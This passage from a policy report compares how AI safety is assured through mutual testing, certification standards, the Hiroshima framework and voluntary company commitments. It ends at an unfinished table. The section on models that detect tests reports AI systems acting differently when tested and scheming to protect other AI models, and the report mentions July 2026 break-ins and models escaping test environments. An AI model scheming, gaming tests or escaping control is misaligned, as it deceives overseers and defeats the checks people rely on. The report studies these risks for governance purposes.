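Another scheme asks companies to describe their own practices. The G7 group of large democracies agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and called the initiative the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, opened a reporting framework for it. Companies that choose to take part answer a questionnaire on seven subjects:

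- how they identify and evaluate risks
- how they manage risks and protect information
- what they publish about their systems
- how they govern themselves and handle incidents
- how they label AI-generated content
- what safety research they fund
- how they serve wider human interests

When the OECD analysed the answers in September 2025, 20 organisations had reported. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also organisations that train no frontier models.

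The OECD publishes the companies' answers, so anyone can compare what two companies say about external testing or notice that one has avoided a question. It does not audit the answers, so a company can describe its best procedure and leave out how often staff skip it. Nobody has to read the report, question the company or record what it should improve.

The Hiroshima framework could add a round of written questions like the one under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Companies and safety institutes would ask questions about each report, and the OECD would publish the replies. This would still be weaker than an inspection, but companies would find it harder to leave a vague answer unclarified.

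### Do competitors share the damage?

The aftermath of the July incidents suggests that AI companies, like American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, can suffer for one another's accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins, but the European Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies.

Developers cooperate when they all stand to lose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft.

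Unlike the nuclear operators of 1979, AI developers compete for the same customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in a game where each does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. A company can also gain from a rival's embarrassment. When an interviewer asked about OpenAI's test, Musk, who owns a competitor of both OpenAI and Anthropic, called it somewhat reckless and said that Anthropic cared more about safety, Infobae reports.

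A reviewer's motives affect how reliable its warnings are. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw. An impartial reviewer warns about 90% of the flawed models and wrongly warns about 10% of the sound ones. That makes 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so a model that receives a warning has a 69% chance of being seriously flawed. The table compares this reviewer with two others.

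| Reviewer (invented figures) | Warns about flawed models | Warns about sound models | Chance of a flaw after a warning | Chance of a flaw after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Wants to delay a rival | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Goes easy on a partner | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

The hostile reviewer's warnings are mostly false, but a pass from it is almost as reassuring as one from the impartial reviewer. The friendly reviewer errs the other way and passes half the flawed models. Leniency may be the greater danger when two companies test each other, because each knows that the other could respond to a harsh report with one of its own. Ehsan fears that dominant companies could certify each other and shut out smaller competitors without making anyone safer.

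One remedy is to require reviewers to hand over the prompts and settings behind a warning, so that a safety institute can repeat the test. The public would then not have to trust the competitor's motives. Repeating tests is less effective against leniency, because it cannot reveal a test that the reviewer chose not to run. Another remedy is to use reviewers with no stake in the competition between developers. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for independent evaluators inside each company, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supports, takes this approach. This is third-party audit, and it gives up some of the expertise that made competitors attractive as reviewers.

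### Trade secrets and competition law

A developer that lets a rival test its model reveals the model's weaknesses. Ehsan argues that this disadvantage is immediate, while the safety benefit is spread over everyone. The rival could also use the test conversations for distillation. The terms of the 2026 agreement, which allowed access only through an API and no data retention, would have reduced both risks but also kept testers away from internal models and documents.

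Technology may eventually ease this conflict. Secure computation can let an evaluator run confidential questions on a confidential model without either side revealing its secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and the British institute. The computation took just over a minute, but it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of sample data in place of a secret biological test. In a more recent trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, and the participants published their method but no score. Hiding the prompts also stops a developer from training its model to pass the test. These techniques do not give a competitor free access to a company's premises, so they suit tests of a model better than reviews of a company.

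Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when its rivals can release a model. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They accepted comments on new guidelines until May 2026 but had not issued any when the article appeared.

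In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The suit concerns the pace of development, so an exchange of test results seems easier to defend if each company then decides alone whether to release its model. An agreement to wait for a competitor's approval would be riskier. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise against both while the case is open.

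The companies disagree about how serious the problem is. Anthropic proposed a limited waiver from the government, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would probably protect a warning about a dangerous model, but whether it would protect routine mutual testing depends on the final wording.

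### Models that change, and models that detect tests

The Carnegie Endowment points out that AI models change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities in them. Reactors change little between inspections. The results of the 2025 exercise were published about seven weeks after testing ended, which is quick by nuclear standards, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by then. If a developer released a model every three months and reviewers came every two years, as INPO's do, seven out of eight models would go unreviewed.

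Reviews could instead follow each significant change to a model. This would require tests that are easy to repeat. OpenAI recommends standard testing software and thinks government institutes are well placed to help provide it. Anthropic prefers to publish its test materials so that anyone can use them. Developers could then train their models on the published questions, so testers would also need to keep some questions secret.

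A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which would make even a prompt and honest review unreliable. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 treated its instructions as possible role-play or manipulation and obeyed neither those instructions nor the attacker. Artificial tests can also exaggerate danger. A Google DeepMind team found that scheming almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Testers can make scenarios more realistic and read the model's private reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. They would need the developer's permission to read that reasoning, and Anthropic had no such access in 2025.

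### Do findings change behaviour?

A test may have little effect on what a developer does with a model. The British institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI released a version to the public anyway and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model of similar ability. OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable, but the test did not determine it, because no rule specified what a developer should do after such a result.

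Musk's answer is liability, because a company that ignored a competitor's public warning and then caused harm would be in a weak position in court. Ehsan points out that a company can avoid the warning by staying out of the scheme, and that the more a warning would damage its legal position, the stronger its reason not to join. He concludes that cross-testing would have to be compulsory, which would make peer review a way of enforcing regulation. Europe has already made peer review compulsory for nuclear regulators, but no government requires AI developers to test one another's models.

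### The five questions

No existing scheme combines expert reviewers, deep access and consequences. The table includes the Hiroshima framework because it could become the basis for a review.

| | Tests between companies | Joint tests by institutes | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is promised | Nothing lasting; the 2025 exercise took place once | To compare and improve test methods | To describe the company's own practices |
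| Who checks, with what access | A competitor, through an API | Government testers, with no right to see unreleased models | Nobody |
| What follows from failure | Published criticism | Lessons for the next test | No penalty |
| Who is covered | OpenAI and Anthropic | Institutes from nine countries and the EU; no developer is a member | Organisations that volunteer, 20 by September 2025 |
| What outsiders see | Both companies' reports | Reports on methods and some results | The company's answers |

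## Non-binding safety standards

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests, and they had not agreed on a minimum result that a model had to achieve. A safety standard can set that minimum. Committees of experts write most standards. A certificate shows outsiders that someone has checked a company against a standard, but its value depends on what the standard covers.

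### Management, process and performance

A helmet factory can follow a management standard, which covers how the company runs itself, including who answers for quality, what records staff keep and how managers correct mistakes. It can also follow a process standard, which covers a particular job, such as choosing helmets from each batch for testing. A performance standard covers the helmet itself, which is mostly what a parent buying one cares about. Under the European performance standard, EN 1078, testers put a dummy head in the helmet and drop it so that it hits a steel anvil at about 5.4 metres per second. The head must not decelerate at more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity.

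The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies made up of national members, published it in December 2023. To meet it, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and audit itself. The standard lists 38 controls, and a company can leave one out if it gives a reason. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a reckless company with good paperwork could pass.

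| Kind of standard | AI example | What a certificate would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a working system for managing AI | Whether its models are safe |
| Process | A set method for testing a model's resistance to misuse | Testers followed the method | Whether the result was good enough |
| Performance | A maximum rate of harmful answers | The model stayed within the limit in the test | Whether the test resembles real use |

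In 2024 *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and were moving on to management and process, but had done less on measurement and performance. One reason is that the same management standard can apply to a bank and a frontier developer, while a performance standard requires agreement on a danger, a test and a limit.

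Proving that a model keeps within a limit also takes a lot of testing. Suppose a standard allowed one harmful answer per 1,000 requests. A model exactly at that limit would get through *n* random requests without a harmful answer with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 requests. In general, for 95% confidence:

clean tests needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable rate

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. Computers can run that many, but the calculation assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of what users will send. Attackers keep rewording a request until one version works, and for some dangers one success may be enough to cause harm.

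In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released something fairly close to a performance standard: AILuminate, a benchmark of about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm. A system gets the top grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. But the prompts resemble those of ordinary users more than those of determined attackers, so a top grade would be weak evidence that a system resists misuse by experts.

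### What stands behind a certificate

Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. How far a customer in Brazil can trust it depends on the standard itself, the auditor, the auditor's accreditation and whether that accreditation is recognized abroad. The auditor was Schellman, an American firm. The ANSI National Accreditation Board accredited Schellman, which means it checked the firm's competence. Accreditation bodies in many countries, including the United States, China and Brazil, have agreed to treat one another's accreditation of management auditors as equivalent. They evaluate each new member before admitting it, so the final check behind the certificate is peer review among accreditation bodies.

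The auditor's client pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Accreditation is meant to counter this, but an accreditation body can check only a sample of an auditor's work. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, their requirements for auditors of AI management systems, only in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement. Recognition abroad concerns the auditor's competence and does not oblige the Brazilian government to accept the certificate in place of its own rules. That would take an agreement between states.

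Even flawless certification shows only that a company meets the standard's requirements. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 do not prove that Schellman made a mistake in certifying the company, because a certificate for good management does not guarantee that a model will stay inside its test environment.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A law can refer to a standard without making it compulsory. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national and international standards into it. A developer may choose which standards to use, but one that ignored them all would struggle to provide the required description.

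Buyers can demand a certificate too. If a hospital's contract requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a supplier that lets its certificate lapse is in breach. Insurers can also require certification, as they require membership of INPO, the American nuclear operators' body. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for companies whose agents pass an audit against it.

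Courts may treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care. This defence has had limits since at least *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. The appeals court held the owner liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI developer that followed the usual standard would have a useful argument in court, but could still lose.

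The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002, Peru successfully used this requirement to challenge a European Union rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, although an international food standard let sellers use it for others with a qualifying word. However, the agreement covers goods, and access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, so it's unclear how far a developer's home government could rely on the agreement.

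This gives governments a reason to get their own practice into an international standard early. According to 24 Chasa's *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report on a Chinese regulator's press conference in November 2026, the EU has adopted an international standard on data quality for machine learning whose development China led. China plans to adapt another 78 of its national AI standards for international use. The regulator said the data standard would help assess compliance with European requirements, but it will have legal effect in the EU only if the European Commission takes a further step.

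### The EU's harmonised standards

Since 1985, many EU product laws have contained only essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure in its reply to a recent inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, a recognised standards organisation drafts it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers, though they can still try to prove otherwise. A company may also comply by other means, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

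For AI, the Commission gave this work to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. It made its first request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. The current request covers high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit. It does not cover Article 55, so the Code of Practice remains the main guide for models with systemic risk.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. A company that follows EN 18286 in full could still have to show separately that its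 recruitment software is accurate.

Other standards were still drafts in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC sent *AI Risk Management* (2026) to its national members for comment in May, along with drafts on cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and logging (*prEN 18229-1*). The catalogue entries for the cybersecurity and logging drafts give planned publication dates.

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Gives a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026 |
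| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | Publication planned for May 2027 |

The standards were originally due by August 2025. Euronews (2025) reported in April of that year that the work would run into 2026. This delay was one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for recruitment, credit and similar uses by 16 months. The AI Act had allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies did not deliver.

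The delay will have some lasting effects. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore avoid the rules indefinitely, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Lawmakers also chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

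EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard appears on schedule on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes equally long to give it legal effect, companies will have about three months to implement it before the law applies. Another three-month delay would leave them no time.

Providers usually follow harmonised standards without any outside check. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. A provider of biometric systems can choose to do the same if it fully applies the harmonised standards, but otherwise it must go to an independent body. For biometric systems, applying the standards can therefore replace an outside check that would have given the public more assurance.

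### What nuclear standards have that AI standards lack

The IAEA's nuclear safety standards have three levels: basic principles, requirements that use the word "shall", and guides that use "should". Despite the "shall", the requirements are only advice to most states most of the time.

The IAEA's safety standards become binding in several ways. The agency's statute applies them to its own operations. A state that wants the agency's technical help signs an agreement to apply them to the assisted project. Many governments also copy them into national law or licence conditions. The rules on transporting radioactive material have gone furthest towards becoming binding. A container for the most dangerous cargoes must survive a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface and half an hour in a fire at 800°C. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, included these rules in its own rules for carrying dangerous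 goods by air, and governments enforce them at airports.

The transport rules are performance standards, and many countries adopted them partly because any competent laboratory can repeat the drop and fire tests. No comparable tests exist for dangerous AI capabilities. International AI bodies also have nothing that states need and that they could offer in return for applying their standards.

IAEA standards depend on regulators choosing to use them, unless a law or agreement makes them binding. The Carnegie Endowment's study of Fukushima concluded that TEPCO and the Japanese regulator had not followed international standards and good practice on tsunamis. Japan, like other member states, had helped write those standards, but nothing obliged it to apply them to its own reactors.

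### Work on frontier models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for managing AI risks, in January 2023. In 2024 NIST listed the subjects it considered ready for international standards, including testing methods, transparency about training data and incident response plans. It thought that others, such as ways of interpreting what happens inside a model, needed more scientific work first. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, issued draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. If evaluators adopted these practices, two institutes would be less likely to get different results for the same model.

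The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has published standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, and is working on a series about testing. Most of this work concerns AI in general. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how its members assess severe risks. These reports mainly describe what the companies do, and nobody certifies developers against them.

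*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* considers which countries should write which standards. A small group of like-minded governments could agree on safety thresholds quickly, because they tolerate similar levels of risk, but other countries might not accept those thresholds. The United States and China would do better to begin with processes, such as incident response plans. The ISO and IEC committee includes many more countries and has the most legitimacy, but it is slow. If this is right, performance limits for frontier models will probably start as the standards of one group of countries, and developers outside the group will have little reason to feel bound by them.

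China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance. The national cybersecurity standards committee released the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use and, since the second version, knock-on effects on society. It suggests grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that China's policy documents also propose guidelines for trustworthy AI to address loss of control. The framework sets no quantitative limit on that risk.

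For chatbots, however, the same Chinese committee has set the kind of limits that Western standards mostly lack. Its 2024 requirements for generative AI services call for at least 90% of a sample of answers to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Companies use these requirements in the security assessment they need before launching a chatbot to the Chinese public, which gives the requirements much of the force of law. But many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and other people's rights, so a model could pass and still be dangerous if a skilled biologist misused it.

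### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the EU's AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The complaint matters because harmonised standards have legal effects, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that they form part of EU law.

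The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing who the experts work for. There is some evidence of balance. In a letter of January 2025, the European Commission (2025) named trade unions, equality bodies and the children's rights group 5Rights among the participants. The consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a list of participants does not show whose views prevailed, and without knowing the experts' affiliations, outsiders can neither confirm nor refute the charge of domination.

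The Commission's stronger defence is that industry does not make the final decision. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers, about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. These checks should stop a standard that plainly falls short of the law. They are weaker against lenient choices within the law, such as how often to repeat a test, because the Commission may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. In late November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More transparency would let others check the complaint, though it would not change who sits on the committee.

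Excluding industry from standard-setting would be a poor way to limit its influence, since companies employ many of the people who know how the systems work. The IAEA instead gives the final say to committees of officials from national regulators, but AI regulators have far fewer experts to send to such committees.

Readers usually have to buy safety standards. ISO and IEC get part of their income from selling them, and EN 18286 is also for sale. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, so people can ask the EU institutions for access. The IAEA, by contrast, publishes its safety standards online for free.

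### Do standards freeze practice?

ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner. ISO/IEC 42001 came out less than a year after GPT-4, and a limit based on the tests of that time would be nearly useless for the models of 2026. The standard has aged better because it doesn't specify tests, and its advice that companies assess their risks is still sensible. Management standards can therefore last for years, but they provide little information about safety compared with performance standards, which go out of date quickly.

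One way round this is to keep the duty to test in a slow, widely agreed standard, and let a technical institute update the tests and limits every few months, though fewer people would get to comment on each change. CEN and CENELEC have already given up some review to save time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft to skip the final vote if national members approve it at the comment stage, and leaves the members' comments for the next edition. The two organisations call the measure exceptional and temporary. A standard can therefore take legal effect with known faults, but this may still be better for companies than having no standard when the law applies.

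### The five questions

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU harmonised AI standards | IAEA safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is promised | To manage AI under the company's own policies | To meet detailed specifications for high-risk systems | To follow the standards where a law, licence or assistance agreement requires it |
| Who checks, with what access | An auditor the company pays, within a scope the company chooses | Usually the provider itself; authorities can investigate later | National regulators; IAEA teams by invitation |
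| What follows from failure | Loss of the certificate, and perhaps of customers | Loss of the presumption; penalties if the provider also breaks the law | Recommendations, or penalties under national law |
| Who is covered | Any organisation that applies | Providers of high-risk systems that choose to use them; not frontier models as such | All states as advice; the IAEA's own operations and assisted projects as a duty |
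| What outsiders see | The certificate, but not the audit report | The provider's declaration that it complies, but not the full technical file | The standards, and reports that host countries agree to publish |

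## Voluntary commitments by companies and governments

A company that makes a voluntary commitment chooses the wording itself or negotiates it with the government that will announce it, whereas a committee usually writes a safety standard before any particular company adopts it. Breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself unlawful, so outsiders need some other reason to expect the company to keep it.

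### What makes a promise credible

Four features help make a voluntary commitment hold. If it is public, customers, journalists and employees can notice when the company breaks it. If it is precise, they can prove the breach. Outside checks provide evidence that the company did not select. The company also needs something to lose by backing out, such as contracts, staff or a government's goodwill.

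A company considering quietly breaking a promise can weigh the gain against the expected loss, as a developer might with an EU fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping a promised round of tests lets a developer release a model two weeks early and gain $100 million, but exposure would cost it $400 million in lost contracts. If the promise is vague and nobody checks, the chance of exposure may be only 10%. The expected loss is then $40 million, so the developer skips the tests. If an auditor raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss rises to $200 million and the developer runs the tests. But if a rival is about to release a similar model, the two weeks might be worth $300 million, and the developer would skip the tests even with the auditor.

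A company can also withdraw a promise openly, in which case the only deterrent is how other people react. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. The policy writer Peter Wildeford recounts this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* and argues that backtracking can provoke public anger and government action, but only if people are paying attention.

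### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to:

- test their models before release, partly with outside experts
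- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves
- let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- help users recognise AI-generated content
- publish what their systems can and cannot do
- prioritise research on risks to society
- develop AI that helps with society's greatest problems

Anyone can check whether a company has a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but it is much harder to check whether the company has "prioritised" a kind of research, because the commitment sets no budget or number of staff.

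Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored each of the 16 companies on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only 53%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

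A company that scores zero may still protect its weights, since security staff have good reasons not to publish the details. But it could let an independent expert inspect its defences and publish only the conclusion. The scores therefore measure fairly well how much assurance the companies give, though they are a poor guide to how safe the companies are. Three years after the first promises, a foreign government relying on public evidence would still know very little about whether most of these companies could prevent the theft of their weights.

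### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, cover companies from a wider range of countries. The first signatories included Zhipu (now Z.AI) from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea and Mistral AI from France, as well as the large American developers. Four more companies joined later.

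The Seoul text is also more precise. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain at what point severe risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep risks below that point. If the company could not keep them below it, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

The deadline had some effect. Wildeford lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 among the documents that companies released around the Paris summit. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Z.AI published its framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI in 2026.

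In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 52%. Most companies had not put a number on the risk they would tolerate or named the capabilities at which they would pause development. The Seoul text did not require numbers, so a low score on that criterion is not necessarily a breach. A framework with no clear stopping point is closer to a breach, because nobody can tell when the promise not to develop a model applies.

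In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu (Z.AI), signed a separate set of commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. Much of this resembles the American promises of 2023. They did not promise to define intolerable risks or to stop if they could not control them, so Z.AI promised more in the Seoul commitments than in the Chinese ones.

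The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. A Chinese company that broke its promises might therefore annoy officials whose approval it needs, which could be a stronger deterrent than bad publicity. However, people outside China would not necessarily hear about the broken promises. In July 2026 CAICT launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). If foreign evaluators could use it to test Chinese models and publish the results, the initiative would provide some of the missing outside scrutiny.

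### A promise that its author withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was long the best-known commitment of this kind. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

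The company argued that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also considered some of the strongest safeguards too difficult for a company to achieve alone. In place of the pause, it now publishes roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

This argument has some merit. In the earlier example with ten developers, perfect safety at four of them still left a 47% chance of catastrophe, and a pause by one would achieve less. Anthropic also announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the old text, and outsiders may learn more from regular risk reports than from a pledge about a future emergency. But the argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By the time of the change, Anthropic had more to lose by keeping it. A unilateral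 promise to stop is most likely to lapse when competition is close, which is also when outsiders most need it.

The pledges of September 2026 concern access for evaluators rather than stopping development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see models that a company uses only internally. The EU's rules largely do not cover these models, and competitors could not access them through an API in 2025. A company would also find it awkward to remove the evaluators, because they would know what they had been examining when it asked them to leave.

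How much assurance the September pledges give will depend on their terms. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss, and who needs its permission to publish, is not much more independent than an employee. The public would need to know who appoints the evaluators, which systems they can access, whom they can warn and what happens if the company ends the arrangement. The nearest thing to a deadline is in a broader agreement, in which both companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. This would not by itself fulfil the September pledges, because an auditor can visit only occasionally and see only selected systems.

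### The White House Accord

That agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about the far more capable systems that MIRI wants to prohibit. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but did not sign the new accord.

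The text takes up a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses, under which each company will:

1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems
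2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in two ways. It applies during training, when the EU's rules have little force. It also requires an outside check on a company's controls as well as tests of individual models.

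Its weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer set its alarm to go off only after an agent had broken into 50 computers, and the alarm did so, the auditor could truthfully report that it worked. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The four clauses also do not oblige a company to publish the auditor's findings or delay a release after a bad report, although Mark Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology.

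The board committee may matter more than it seems. Directors can question and replace executives, and a written warning from an auditor makes it hard for directors to claim later that they did not know. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's directors could face a similar suit if they ignored their own auditor. Such a suit would primarily protect shareholders, and only after the harm had occurred.

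Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". Breaking it may still carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. It has long treated it as deception when a company breaks its own published privacy policy, and could try the same argument against a company that advertised an independent audit and never arranged one. A vague promise is safer for the company here too, since the FTC would have to show that the company had misled people.

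The accord contained no timetable, and for two months little happened in public. The six companies then met administration officials on 3 December. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet that quotes a White House statement, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech press, give these deadlines:

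| By | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
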